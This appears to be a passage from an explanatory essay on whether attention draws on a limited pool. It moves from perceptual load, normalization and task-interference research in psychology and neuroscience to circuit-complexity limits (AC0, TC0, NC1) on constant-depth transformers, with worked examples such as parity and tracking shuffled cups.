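Some of these researchers also concluded that dilution was wrong, because the crowded displays had not reduced interference. Benoni (2025), in *Does the absence of the load effect imply the absence of the dilution effect?*, disagrees. A crowded display makes the search harder and adds neutral letters. The harder search may increase interference, perhaps because slower responses give the distractor more time to take effect, while the extra letters may reduce it. Benoni, Zivony and Tsal repeated the 2004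 experiment and added a display that was crowded but easy to search. That display reduced interference whether or not the trials were mixed.

Focusing attention may matter as much as load. Johnson and colleagues also ran their experiment with a cue that told people where the target would be. Interference fell to 8 milliseconds among O's and 11 among similar letters, although both tasks were easy with the cue. Benoni and Tsal attribute the result for similar letters to dilution. But the cue had almost the same effect among O's, which suggests that people focused on the right place and had little trouble ignoring everything else.

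Perceptual load is thus at most one of several influences on distraction. The best evidence that it has its own effect comes from tasks with identical displays, but Wilson and colleagues found that a more demanding search can increase interference even when the letters on the screen are the same.

### A metabolic limit

A physical measure of capacity would make it easier to define. In *Attention and Capacity Limits in Perception* (2020), Bruckmaier, Tachtsidis, Lavie and colleagues propose that the brain's energy supply sets the limit. Neural activity uses a lot of energy, and earlier research suggests that the brain's total supply stays the same however hard a person is thinking. If so, cells that process the relevant items can use more energy only if others use less.

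The researchers shone near-infrared light through the skull to track the state of an enzyme that cells use to produce energy. Participants watched a rapid series of colored crosses. In the easy task, they responded to any red cross, and in the hard task, they responded to upright purple crosses and inverted blue ones. On half of the runs, participants had to ignore a flickering checkerboard around the crosses. The two tasks used the same displays and differed only in their instructions.

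During the hard task, energy metabolism increased in the parts of the visual cortex that responded to the crosses, while metabolism associated with the checkerboard decreased. The two changes were negatively correlated over time, as a trade-off would imply.

This is the most direct evidence for a rivalrous quantity behind perceptual load, but it doesn't show that the quantity is energy. The first experiment had only 16 participants. The measurements covered only the visual cortex, so they can't establish that the brain's total energy supply is constant. The direction of cause is also uncertain. If attention suppresses the response to the checkerboard for some other reason, the cells involved will need less energy. Butkus, Ying and Kriegeskorte (2026) write in *Attention enables flexible energy-efficient vision* that nobody had rigorously demonstrated how attention makes efficient use of energy,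 and they offer a model.

### Testing the prediction on any system

Load theory's central prediction is that a distractor has less influence when the relevant task is more demanding. That influence is the difference between a system's performance with a misleading distractor and with a neutral one. The prediction doesn't depend on brain metabolism or on the system being a brain, so an experiment can test it in other systems by making the task more demanding while keeping the input the same, then measuring whether the distractor's influence falls.

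The disputes over the human experiments suggest some precautions for testing load theory. There should be evidence, separate from the drop in interference, that one task is more demanding than the other. The added demand should fall on perceiving the relevant items, since the theory predicts that demands on cognitive control increase interference. The task should also be made harder without adding items to the input, because extra items could reduce interference through dilution, or through a softmax, whose weights always sum to 1. A suitable test for a language model would use the same text with an easy and a hard question about one passage, and measure how much a misleading passage elsewhere in the text changes each answer.

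## Can load effects arise without a pool?

The evidence for a pool of attention is mostly indirect. Psychologists see performance fall as demands rise and infer that something has run short. David Navon, who had developed the economic version of the theory with Gopher, came to doubt this inference. His critique, *Resources* (1984), is subtitled "a theoretical soup stone?", after the folk tale in which a traveler promises to make soup from a stone, and the villagers credit the stone for soup made with their own vegetables and meat.

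Navon argued that many effects that psychologists read as signs of limited resources are equally likely without any such limit. He examined three tests that seemed more diagnostic than the rest. These assume that making a task harder hurts performance more when fewer resources are available for it, for example because a second task is using some. Navon found severe constraints on what these tests can establish. Such a test could mislead if a second task doubled a person's errors just by disturbing the first. Errors would rise from 5% to 10% on an easy task and from 10% to 20% on a hard one. The increase would be twice as large on the hard task, as resource theory predicts, even though no resource had run out.

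Navon traced most of resource theory's problems to its self-reinforcing concept of resources, which can be used to explain both interference and its absence. He thought some circularity was tolerable in a concept that explains and predicts a wide range of findings, but wrote that resource theory may turn out to be "excess baggage" if it does not.

### Slower and less accurate without a shortage

Gordon Logan's *Imagine No Resources* (2026) challenges limited-capacity theories in general, from Broadbent's to Kahneman's. Logan finds few satisfactory answers in them to why capacity is limited or what role it plays in the computations that attention tasks require. He also shows that models with unlimited, limited and fixed capacity can all produce the load effects usually taken as evidence for limited capacity.

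A standard calculation, simpler than a full model of attention, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that recognizing a letter takes 100 milliseconds on average, with random variation that follows an exponential distribution, and that a person has to recognize all n letters in a display before answering. If capacity is unlimited, each letter takes no longer in company than alone. The person answers when the slowest letter is done, which on average takes

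100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) milliseconds

If capacity is fixed, the letters share a constant total processing speed, and when one is finished, its share goes to the unfinished ones. Finishing all n letters then takes 100 × n milliseconds on average. Limited capacity covers the cases between fixed and unlimited capacity.

| Letters | Unlimited capacity | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
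| 2 | 150 ms | 200 ms |
| 4 | 208 ms | 400 ms |
| 8 | 272 ms | 800 ms |

Responses slow down in both columns as the display grows. In the unlimited case, this is only because a larger display is more likely to contain a letter that happens to take long. Response times grow differently in the two columns, but this doesn't establish a shared supply, because a person who recognized the letters strictly one at a time, as in a queue, would also need 100 × n milliseconds on average.

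Accuracy can fall for a similar reason. Ruth Rosenholtz, a vision scientist, discusses an example in *Visual Attention in Crisis* (2024). When experimenters mark some items in a display as possible targets, people search those items about as well as if the others weren't there. This looks like a limited capacity that people have concentrated on fewer items. But John Palmer and colleagues showed in 1993 that an ideal observer with unlimited capacity, one that makes the best possible use of noisy information, would improve in the same way. Any distractor may look like the target by chance. If this happens with probability p for each item, the chance of at least one false alarm among n items is

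1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each item independently has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% with one item and 34% with eight. Observers who know that only some items matter can ignore false alarms from the rest. However, this does not explain all search results. Rosenholtz notes that later experiments with similar methods found signs of limited capacity.

### Gain control and normalization

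Logan proposes that attention is a process of choice. It selects the information a person needs by multiplicative gain control, which means multiplying some signals to make them stronger, and normalization constrains the processing. A well-known model of this type comes from John Reynolds and David Heeger. As *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal* describes it, attention multiplies the signals in a selected region, and a broader pool of activity then suppresses them by division. ("Pool" here means a group of signals, not a supply.) A stripped-down version for a few stimuli is

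Rᵢ = gᵢDᵢ / (s + Σⱼ gⱼDⱼ)

where Dᵢ is the strength of the signal from stimulus i, gᵢ is the gain that attention gives it, s is a constant and Rᵢ is the resulting response. Take D = 10 for every stimulus and s = 2:

- A single stimulus with a gain of 1 produces a response of 0.83.
- If a second stimulus appears, each response falls to 0.45.
- If attention raises the gain on one of them to 4, its response recovers to 0.77 and the other falls to 0.19.
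- If attention raises the gain on both to 4, each response is only 0.49.

Here a person could apply the gain to everything without using up any resource. But doing so would be almost useless, because neither response can exceed 0.5 while both stimuli have the same gain. Selective attention is therefore useful even without a limited supply of attention. In *Spatiotemporal normalization incentivizes selective attention across space and time*, Chapman and Denison (2026) point out that existing normalization models include attention but do not explain why its trade-offs arise, and they test whether normalization itself is the reason.

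One could object that this is just a pool under another name. When s is small, the responses add up to about 1 however many stimuli there are, so whatever one gains, the others lose. That makes the responses rivalrous. But what they share is a total response strength, not a supply of processing that any task could use, and only signals with a common denominator compete. The cost also depends on what else is present, and not directly on how difficult the task is. (The softmax in a transformer's attention heads has much the same form.)

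Neural recordings are fairly consistent with this account. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, assumed that attention works only through normalization, and reproduced key effects of attention on individual neurons. *Neural Mechanisms of Visual Working Memory Capacity Limitations in the Common Marmoset* extends the idea to memory. As the load increased, two marmosets got worse at remembering positions, and their neurons' firing rates rose less than proportionally. Normalization explained the rates better than simple summation or a winner-take-all rule. Neither alternative is a resource model, so the comparison isn't direct evidence against a pool.

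### Competition inside the visual cortex

Scalf, Torralbo and colleagues (2013), in *Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources*, attribute limited capacity to competition between stimuli in the brain. Nearby stimuli activate separate cells early in vision, but these cells feed into later ones that respond to larger areas of the visual field, and there the stimuli inhibit one another. Two stimuli within the area covered by one such cell evoke less activity than the sum of what each evokes alone. Attention to one biases the competition in its favor, and the cell then responds nearly as if the other were absent. Robert Desimone and John Duncan called this account biased competition.

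The protection fails when people attend to several competitors at once. Scalf and Diane Beck measured activity in V4, a visual area whose cells each cover about four to six degrees of the visual field. An attended item evoked a weaker signal if people also attended to its two neighbors than if they ignored them. This difference disappeared when the items appeared one after another, or when the neighbors were on the opposite side of the visual field, where they activated different cells.

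Behavior depends on spacing in the same way. People can identify more letters and track more moving objects when these are farther apart. A single general pool doesn't explain this, since the number of items and the task stay the same. People also do better when items are divided between the two hemispheres, but this is weaker evidence against pools because a resource theorist can propose a separate pool for each hemisphere. Scalf and colleagues themselves don't regard competition in the visual cortex as the only source of limited capacity.

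### A limit on complexity

Rosenholtz has a different explanation for many of the classic results. Researchers have used two methods to decide which tasks need attention. In visual search, a task counts as demanding if people are slow to find the target among distractors. In dual-task experiments, it counts as demanding if performance suffers when people also do a task at the center of their gaze. The two methods don't agree as they should. For example, people find it hard to search for one kind of scene among others, but they can classify a scene at the edge of vision while doing another task.

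Rosenholtz attributes the disagreement to crowding, the jumbling of closely spaced items away from the center of gaze. On her account, peripheral vision summarizes each region with statistics that preserve the gist of a scene but may not preserve which color belongs to which shape. Search displays are usually much more cluttered than dual-task displays, so the same discrimination can be hard in a search task and easy in a dual task. Some experiments that seemed to measure attention may therefore have measured peripheral vision.

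This doesn't explain everything. Rosenholtz banned the word "attention" in her laboratory for a year to see which findings would still need a special explanation, and dual-task costs were among them. An ideal observer with unlimited capacity would have no trouble doing two tasks at once, perhaps using a different part of the brain for each. She concludes that there must be some additional limit.

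Rosenholtz proposes that people are limited in how complex a decision they can make. Telling a coffee table from a dining table is a simple decision that may still produce errors, because the two categories overlap. Other categories don't overlap, but separating them takes a complicated boundary in the space of visual features. Combining two tasks that have two possible answers each produces one task with four possible answers, which usually needs a more complex boundary. If people can't form it, they have to simplify the decision and make mistakes. Rosenholtz argues that the limit can't simply be on the number of tasks or items, since people manage different numbers in different experiments. It can't be on overall difficulty either, because some dual-task experiments adjusted the display times to make the separate tasks equally difficult.

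A complexity limit differs from a pool because it applies to the combination of tasks rather than to the sum of what each would use alone. But Rosenholtz leaves open what complexity is, which could be the number of neurons involved, the curvature of the boundary or the number of flat pieces needed to approximate that boundary. Until someone chooses a measure, the proposal is open to much the same charge of circularity as perceptual load.

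### Tasks that share a representation

Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, trace dual-task costs to the way networks learn. A network can reuse one internal representation for several tasks or build a separate one for each. Reuse makes learning faster and helps the network generalize, but it can prevent the network from doing the tasks at the same time.

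A very small network is enough to show the problem. Its input is a colored shape, and it can respond by voice or by hand. Its hidden layer, between input and output, has two units. The color unit is +1 for red and −1 for green, and the shape unit is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square. Each response is "yes" if its total input is positive and "no" if it is negative. The network has learned to report either feature with either response, so both hidden units connect to both responses. To do a task, it switches on the hidden unit and the response that the task requires.

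Now show it a red square:

1. To report the color by voice, the network switches on the color unit and the voice. The voice receives +1 and answers "yes", which is correct.
2. To report the shape by hand, it switches on the shape unit and the hand. The hand receives −1 and answers "no", also correct.
3. To do both at once, it has to switch on everything. The voice receives +1 from color and −1 from shape, a total of 0, and so does the hand. Neither response has an answer.

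The network still works for a red circle or a green square, where the two features have the same correct response. The failure comes from the connections, not from a lack of units. Even with a thousand copies of each hidden unit, the total would be 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Four hidden units, one for each combination of feature and response, would solve the problem, but the network would then have to learn about color twice. Switching individual connections on and off would also help, so the example depends on control acting on whole units.

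According to work by Giovanni Petri and others, cited by Sagiv and colleagues, even modest overlap between tasks in larger networks can drastically limit how many can run at once, and that limit depends little on the network's size. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deep image-processing networks. Training the networks on one task at a time or on several together controlled how much the tasks overlapped.

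Sagiv and colleagues also asked when sharing is worth it. In their model, an agent earns 1 unit for each correct answer. With shared representations it has to do the tasks in turn, and each delay costs it C units. Suppose that every trial has two tasks. Once fully trained, the agent earns 2 − C per trial with shared representations and 2 with separate ones. If shared representations become reliable after about 200 trials and separate ones after about 400, then over 1,000 trials the agent earns

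- about 800 × (2 − C) with shared representations
- about 600 × 2 with separate ones.

Sharing representations is the better choice whenever C is below 0.5. At C = 0.2, the agent would need about 2,200 trials before separate representations became the better choice. In simulations where the agent had to learn these quantities from experience, it chose shared representations, which are quicker to learn, over a wide range of settings, even when learning to multitask would have brought more reward per trial in the long run. If people resemble this agent, their inability to do two things at once is a side effect of learning quickly.

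The account also predicts that long practice separates the representations. Diao Wenhui reports a study of this in a Chinese news article, *大脑为何难“一心两用”？* ("Why does the brain find it hard to do two things at once?"; 刁, 2026). Mice learned to keep pushing a lever while deciding whether to respond to sounds. Over several weeks, their secondary motor cortex recruited more neurons that served only one task, and the activity patterns for the two tasks became more distinct. When the researchers suppressed this area, practice no longer helped.

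Improvement with practice alone would be weaker evidence, because a resource theorist can say that practice reduces demand. In another recent experiment, people became better at combining two tasks after more than 30,000 training trials in which they sorted pictures of cars. Pedro (2026) argues in *This Study Does Not Show That We Can Multitask* that the sorting had become automatic, which is compatible with a bottleneck for tasks that still need attention.

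### Interference when the task is uncertain

*Feature interference as a neuronal basis for the behavioural cost of task uncertainty*, by Cheng Xue, Marlene Cohen and colleagues, reports the most direct test of interference so far. Hunterton (2026) describes the experiment in *Your brain doesn't run out of room*. More than 200 people and two monkeys watched a striped circle change and reported either how the width of the stripes had changed or how the circle had rotated. They had to work out which feature to report from whether their recent answers had been right, and the correct feature sometimes switched without warning.

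People and monkeys were less accurate when they were unsure of the rule, but an artificial network trained to give correct answers was not. A second network, trained to copy the animals' choices, showed the same drop in accuracy. In that network, and then in the monkeys' neurons, the researchers found that uncertainty strengthened the representation of the irrelevant feature and entangled it with the relevant one. On half of the trials, they stimulated neurons in the monkeys' visual cortex with a weak current. The resulting interference was greatest when uncertainty was high, as they had predicted.

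The first network shows that the task can be done without a loss in performance. It doesn't rule out a pool in the brain, because the network may have had more capacity than it needed. The stimulation results are better evidence, but they come from only two animals, and the experiment varied uncertainty rather than the number of things to do. Xue, Cohen and colleagues hypothesize that interference between representations explains cognitive capacity limits in general.

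### Costs between unrelated tasks

Defenders of capacity can point to the brain's finite number of neurons and finite supply of energy. These must impose some limit, but it may not be the one people reach when they try to do two things at once. Scalf and colleagues point out that a severe lack of glucose or oxygen impairs thinking, but that low levels of either don't explain why well-fed people at sea level fail to attend to everything. They also deny that the brain has too few neurons to represent what a task requires. The point about glucose and oxygen is less of a problem for Lavie's energy hypothesis, which concerns how the brain divides a constant supply of energy, not whether that supply is low.

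The better argument for a pool is that it predicts trade-offs between tasks that have little in common. If arithmetic makes people slower to notice a light, a general pool explains this directly, whereas an interference theorist has to find a mechanism that both tasks use. Faces and houses activate largely separate regions of the visual cortex, yet people find it very difficult to attend to a face and a house at the same time. Scalf and colleagues use this finding to argue against the idea that each brain region has its own pool. The finding is also a problem for any theory on which tasks conflict only where their representations overlap, unless the overlap occurs at a later stage, such as choosing a response.

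Burgoyne and Engle (2020) note that people who do well in one cognitive domain tend to do well in others. They attribute part of the correlation between abilities such as fluid intelligence, working memory and sensory discrimination to attention control, the ability to pursue goals despite distractions. But people could differ in this ability without having different amounts of a resource to divide between tasks.

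*Procedural Control Versus Resources as Potential Origins of Human Hyper Selectivity* (2021) argues that selectivity may also be useful in itself. People can press two piano keys at once, but when experimenters assign one letter to the left hand and another to the right, a nearby letter that calls for the other hand slows people down, because the instruction has turned two compatible movements into alternatives. In another experiment, people searched more slowly when the target could be either of two colors, although two colors are well within most estimates of capacity. On this view, people restrict themselves so that they can monitor whether they are doing what they intended. The article also describes findings that fit neither this view nor the resource view well, such as people's ability to judge the average size of many objects at a glance.

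### Telling the accounts apart

The idea of a single pool can be tested without measuring capacity. If each task has a certain demand at a given level of performance, tasks should rank in the same order of disruptiveness whatever they are paired with. If a task disrupts driving more than listening does, it should also disrupt typing more than listening does. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and a single-pool model would have to explain the interference in all of them with ten demands and one limit. Brooks's experiment already contradicts the simplest version, because pointing was more disruptive than speaking with one kind of material and less disruptive with another. It is still unclear whether there is also some general interference once specific conflicts are accounted for.

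To test whether load effects come from a shared pool or from interference between tasks, researchers need a measure of overlap that doesn't come from the interference itself. They could record neural activity while people or animals do each task alone, calculate how similar the patterns are, and use this to predict how much performance drops when the tasks are combined. If the drop grows with the difficulty of the separate tasks among pairs with equal overlap, that would favor a pool. If it grows with overlap when difficulty is held constant, that would favor interference.

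Artificial networks allow a further test that would be impossible in a brain. Researchers can train networks of different widths on the same tasks, keep the degree of sharing constant, and check whether combining the tasks hurts performance less in wider networks.

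## What can a constant number of layers not compute?

A 32-layer transformer uses the same 32 layers for a one-line question and a thousand-step puzzle, so one would expect some puzzles to be too long for it. Computer scientists make this precise by comparing transformers to Boolean circuits, whose limits they have studied since long before language models existed.

### Circuits, depth and size

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, without loops, that turns a string of zeros and ones into an answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to the time a parallel computation takes, and size corresponds to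 the amount of hardware it uses.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length. Theorists therefore study families of circuits, with one circuit for each input length n, and ask how depth and size grow with n. They usually require that a simple program can generate the family, because otherwise a designer could build the answers into the circuits. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, point out that a family without this restriction could solve a version of the halting problem, which no computer program can solve.

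Three classes of problems matter for transformers. All three allow only circuits of polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR gates can have any number of inputs. One example is adding two binary numbers, even though people learn at school to add one digit at a time, carrying from right to left. There is a carry into a given position exactly when some position to its right has two 1s and every position in between has at least one. An AND gate can check this for each pair of positions, and an OR gate can combine the results for each position. Two numbers of 1,000 digits need about half a million such AND gates, but no more depth than two numbers of ten digits. Yuan and colleagues mistakenly list multi-digit addition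 among the things that constant-depth transformers cannot compute. When a language model gets a long sum wrong, its constant number of layers is not the reason.

TC0 adds threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Because these gates can count, they can easily decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a problem known as parity. One gate checks for at least one 1, the next for at least two, and so on up to n, the length of the string. If the string has three 1s, the first three gates output 1 and the rest output 0. A final gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for three 1s and 0 for any even number. Furst, Saxe and Sipser published a proof in 1984 that parity is not in AC0, so TC0 is strictly larger than AC0.

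NC1 allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels, but each gate has at most two inputs. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates can replace a threshold gate. No one knows whether NC1 contains anything more. One problem in NC1 is keeping track of five cups on a table while someone shuffles them according to a long list of instructions. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC1, so a TC0 circuit for it would make the two classes equal.

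### Why a transformer fits into a shallow circuit

Most of an attention head's operations can run in parallel across positions, so a longer text makes the circuit larger but not deeper. The only steps that combine more numbers as the text grows are the sum of the exponentials in the softmax and the sum of the weighted values.

Threshold gates can compute these sums of n numbers of moderate precision in constant depth, whereas adding only two numbers at a time would require depth that grows with the length of the text. The feed-forward block also has constant depth, so a whole layer does too, as does a stack of 32 or 80 layers.

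How much such a stack can compute depends on numerical precision, the number of bits that the model uses for each number. With constant precision, a sum has a largest possible value. If that value were 8, a head that adds up 1s could not distinguish a text with eight of them from one with 800. With a number of bits that grows like log n, it can count all the way to n. Svete and colleagues proved the following for transformers with a constant number of layers:

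- with constant precision, they can solve exactly the problems in AC0
- with growing precision, they can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

Both results assume that the transformer can use polynomially many padding tokens, which are meaningless symbols such as "..." after the input, and that its residual stream has enough room to distinguish the n positions. Widening the residual stream further, even polynomially in n, does not let the transformer compute more, and neither does precision beyond log n bits. A transformer without padding can compute no more than one with it, so AC0 and TC0 are still upper bounds.

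Real models use a fixed number of bits, so strictly speaking they fall in the constant-precision case. The TC0 bound applies to both constant and growing precision, and the distinction matters little at the lengths of actual texts, because counting to a million takes only 20 bits.

### What padding adds

Each padding token has its own residual stream and goes through every layer, so padding gives the model more computation. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows how a transformer can use this computation to simulate a circuit, with each padding token representing a gate or a wire. One layer copies the outputs of earlier gates to the wires, and the next adds up the wires that lead into each gate. Simulating a circuit ten levels deep therefore takes 20 layers, whether it has a hundred gates or a million, so more padding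 allows for more gates but not more levels.

London and Kanade proved that padding lets transformers with constant precision solve more problems, at least if each input length can have its own weights. Without padding, such a transformer cannot solve some AC0 problems, because it is equivalent to a circuit whose size is limited to a fixed power of n. They could not prove this for growing precision.

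Whether trained models use padding is a separate question. London and Kanade mention that Goyal and colleagues had earlier trained models with up to 50 padding tokens and got better results on common-sense questions and mathematics. When Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots at test time, performance fell.

London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without padding, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position attend to the whole string, instead of only the part before it, kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and models with padding did better still. But all these models had help during training. Those with padding, for example, were trained to predict the outputs of the threshold gates described above as well as the final answer. Without such help, none of the models did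 better than chance at any length, although two layers are enough in principle. The theorems show that some setting of the weights can compute parity, but training may never find it.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in places 1 to 5, and each shuffle moves three of them in a circle. Shuffle A moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in 2 to 3, and the cup in 3 to 1. Shuffle B does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. If A comes first, the cup that started in place 2 moves to 3 and then to 4. If B comes first, it ends up in 3. The final positions therefore depend on the order of the shuffles, not only on how often each one occurs. By contrast, counting the turns is enough to track a coin that someone keeps turning over.

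Given a list of n shuffles, where do the cups end up? The obvious method is to follow the list from beginning to end, which takes n steps. A faster one combines neighboring shuffles into single shuffles:

1. With eight shuffles, the first round combines the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Four remain.
2. The second round combines these four into two.
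3. The third round combines the two into one, which gives the final position of every cup.

Every doubling of the list adds one round, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds and about a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a transformer with a constant number of layers can carry out only a limited number of them.

One remedy is to combine more shuffles per round, which takes a larger table. Shuffles of this kind can put the cups in 60 different orders, so a table for combining two shuffles needs 60² entries, a table for four needs 60⁴, and so on.

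| Shuffles combined at once | Rounds for 1,024 shuffles | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 5 | 13 million |
| 32 | 2 | about 8 × 10⁵⁶ |
| 1,024 | 1 | about 10¹⁸²¹ |

If the number of rounds stays constant while the list grows, the size of the lookup table grows faster than any polynomial. More hardware can replace depth, but this method needs an impractical amount of it. Looking everything up is also a crude method, and the size of the table does not prove that a more efficient one is impossible.

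### A little more depth or a lot more width

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out the pairing method if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input. Their result covers every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states could do by reading the input once from left to right. The cup problem is one of these, with the 60 orders as states. Their construction needs

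4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This comes to 29 layers for 64 shuffles, 45 for 1,024 and 85 for about a million. A 32-layer model such as Llama 2-7B has enough layers for 64 shuffles, and an 80-layer model has enough for 262,144. (In their introduction, Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) These numbers are guarantees that suitable weights exist, not upper limits, since a better construction might manage longer lists with the same depth.

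They proved a similar result for finding out whether a path connects two points in a network. An example is using a list of each employee's manager to find out whether Ana works somewhere below Boris. Following the chain upward takes one step per manager. The faster method works on all pairs of employees at once, first finding who is at most two levels above whom, then at most four, then eight. This takes 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for n people, so 32 layers are enough for 128 people and 80 for more than two billion.

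However, the construction also needs n³ padding tokens, one for every combination of a start, a midpoint and an end. For 128 people, that is about two million tokens. For two billion, it would be about 10²⁸, so context length would become the limit long before the number of layers did.

A transformer with a constant number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width or padding grows polynomially with input length. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as most researchers believe, the transformer's width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to solve the cup problem for ever longer lists. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that chain of thought, where the model writes intermediate text before answering, does not get beyond TC0 if the number of intermediate tokens grows only like log n.

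They tested the theory by training transformers on 100 million lists of permutations of this kind, with lengths of up to 1,024. In one series, all the models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. In the other, they had six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each size, the researchers recorded the longest list on which the best model was still at least 95% accurate. Two simple formulas fit the results well:

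layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7

Under the first formula, a model needs about five more layers to handle twice as many shuffles, close to the four in the theoretical construction. A six-layer model can handle about 23 shuffles and a 24-layer model about 310. Under the second formula, doubling the width adds only seven shuffles. If that held far beyond the tested widths, a six-layer model would have to be hundreds of trillions of numbers wide to match the 24-layer model.

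Theorems about arbitrarily long inputs rarely describe small trained models this well. However, the second formula is based on only four widths, and the researchers chose the best of several training runs for each size, so the formulas describe what training can achieve rather than its typical result. The task is also about as serial as a task can be, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that width may matter more for problems that depend on knowledge or are easy to split into parallel parts.

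### What is proved and what is not

The strongest of these conclusions depend on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which nobody seems to have proved. *TC0 wires*, a page in an online collection of open problems, still listed the question as open in August 2026. A proof would have to show that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomially many threshold gates at every constant depth. Even very shallow circuits are hard to analyze. For circuits with two levels of threshold gates, the best lower bound on the number of gates stayed below n² for a decade, until *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved it.

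This could change quickly. In November 2026, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to prove VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. The conjecture concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits, so the proof does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1. He also mentioned that the two companies had recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another conjecture about how hard certain problems are. It is therefore risky to treat a separation as nearly certain because experts believe in it. If TC0 equals NC1, some constant number of layers would be enough for the cup problem at every length, given growing precision and enough padding.

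Other results need no conjecture. Since parity is not in AC0, no transformer with constant depth and constant precision can compute it for strings of every length. London and Kanade also proved that, at constant precision and with polynomial padding, transformers with any fixed number of layers can solve strictly fewer problems than transformers with some larger number. Polynomial padding therefore cannot always replace extra layers.

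All of these theorems concern growing inputs, which limits what they imply about any particular model. For inputs of up to 1,000 bits, a very large circuit of depth three can compute any function by comparing the input with a list of all the inputs for which the answer is 1. A theorem that rules out constant depth shows only that the required size eventually becomes unreasonable as inputs grow, and it gives no length at which a 32-layer model will fail. In these theorems, solving a problem also means answering correctly on every input, so a model that is right on 99% of the questions people ask may be very useful without solving the problem.

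In practice, a model can fail on inputs that its depth could handle because it learned a poor method, as the parity experiment showed. It can also handle longer inputs than a theoretical construction suggests. By Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 24 layers are enough for only 16 shuffles, but their trained models handled about 310.

### Two problems in the same layers

Suppose that a designer has one transformer with 45 layers and a width of 500, which solves one problem, and another with 20 layers and a width of 300, which solves a second problem. To get a single transformer that solves both, the designer can reserve the first 500 entries of every residual stream vector for the first problem and add 300 for the second. Each problem keeps its own attention heads, and the weights that would connect the two parts are zero. After layer 20, the second part adds only zeros, so its result stays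 in the stream until the end. The combined model has 45 layers and a width of 800. In general,

depth for both = the larger of the two depths

width for both = the sum of the two widths

The same is true of circuits, where two circuits side by side are only as deep as the deeper one. (Real transformers also rescale each vector by its overall magnitude before each block, which ties the two parts together a little. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this in their model by letting each layer select the entries it reads before it rescales them.)

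Depth therefore limits each problem separately. Suppose a model has to decide whether two lists of 1,024 shuffles leave the cups in the same order. By Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each list needs 45 layers. An 80-layer model can process both lists at the same time in the same 45 layers, leaving 35 to compare the results. Using separate layers for each list would take 90, more than the model has. The two lists do, however, have to share the model's width.

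Depths do add up when one problem can't be started until the other is solved. If the final order of the cups determines which of 60 further lists to follow, working through the two lists in turn takes about 90 layers. The model could instead follow all 60 lists from the start and pick the right result at the end, which would take only slightly more than 45 layers but about 60 times the width. The number of layers needed depends on the longest chain of steps in which each step uses the result of the one before. Asking two independent questions in one prompt doesn't lengthen that chain, however hard the second question is.

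Layers therefore don't meet one of the conditions for a pool in Kahneman's sense. Different tasks use the same layers, but one task's use doesn't reduce the depth available to another. A model will fail at a problem that needs more depth than the model has, even if that problem is the only task.

This failure resembles a data-limited one in that removing other tasks wouldn't help, just as turning off the radio doesn't help someone read a distant number plate. But a list of 1,000 shuffles contains all the information the model needs, and more layers would allow it to find the answer. The model fails because it does too little processing, and other tasks didn't cause that shortage.

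### Could tasks compete for layers anyway?

The argument shows that two problems can share layers without interfering with each other if someone chooses the weights to allow it. Training may not produce such weights. If training favors shared representations, as Sagiv and colleagues argued, the sharing could also make usable depth scarce.

A 32-layer model might learn to look up a certain kind of fact in layer 10 and again, less reliably, in layer 20. Suppose it has to process two questions at the same position that each need this lookup, and layer 10 can handle only one. If the second lookup has to happen in layer 20, only 12 layers remain to work with the result, instead of 22. A user might well describe this as the model running out of capacity.

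This objection is reasonable, but it describes two lookups waiting for the same mechanism, or structural interference if they garble each other. Two questions that need different mechanisms would not have this problem, and a third copy of the lookup in layer 11 would nearly remove it without adding any layers. If depth were a shared pool, doing any two demanding tasks at once would hurt performance, whatever mechanisms they used.

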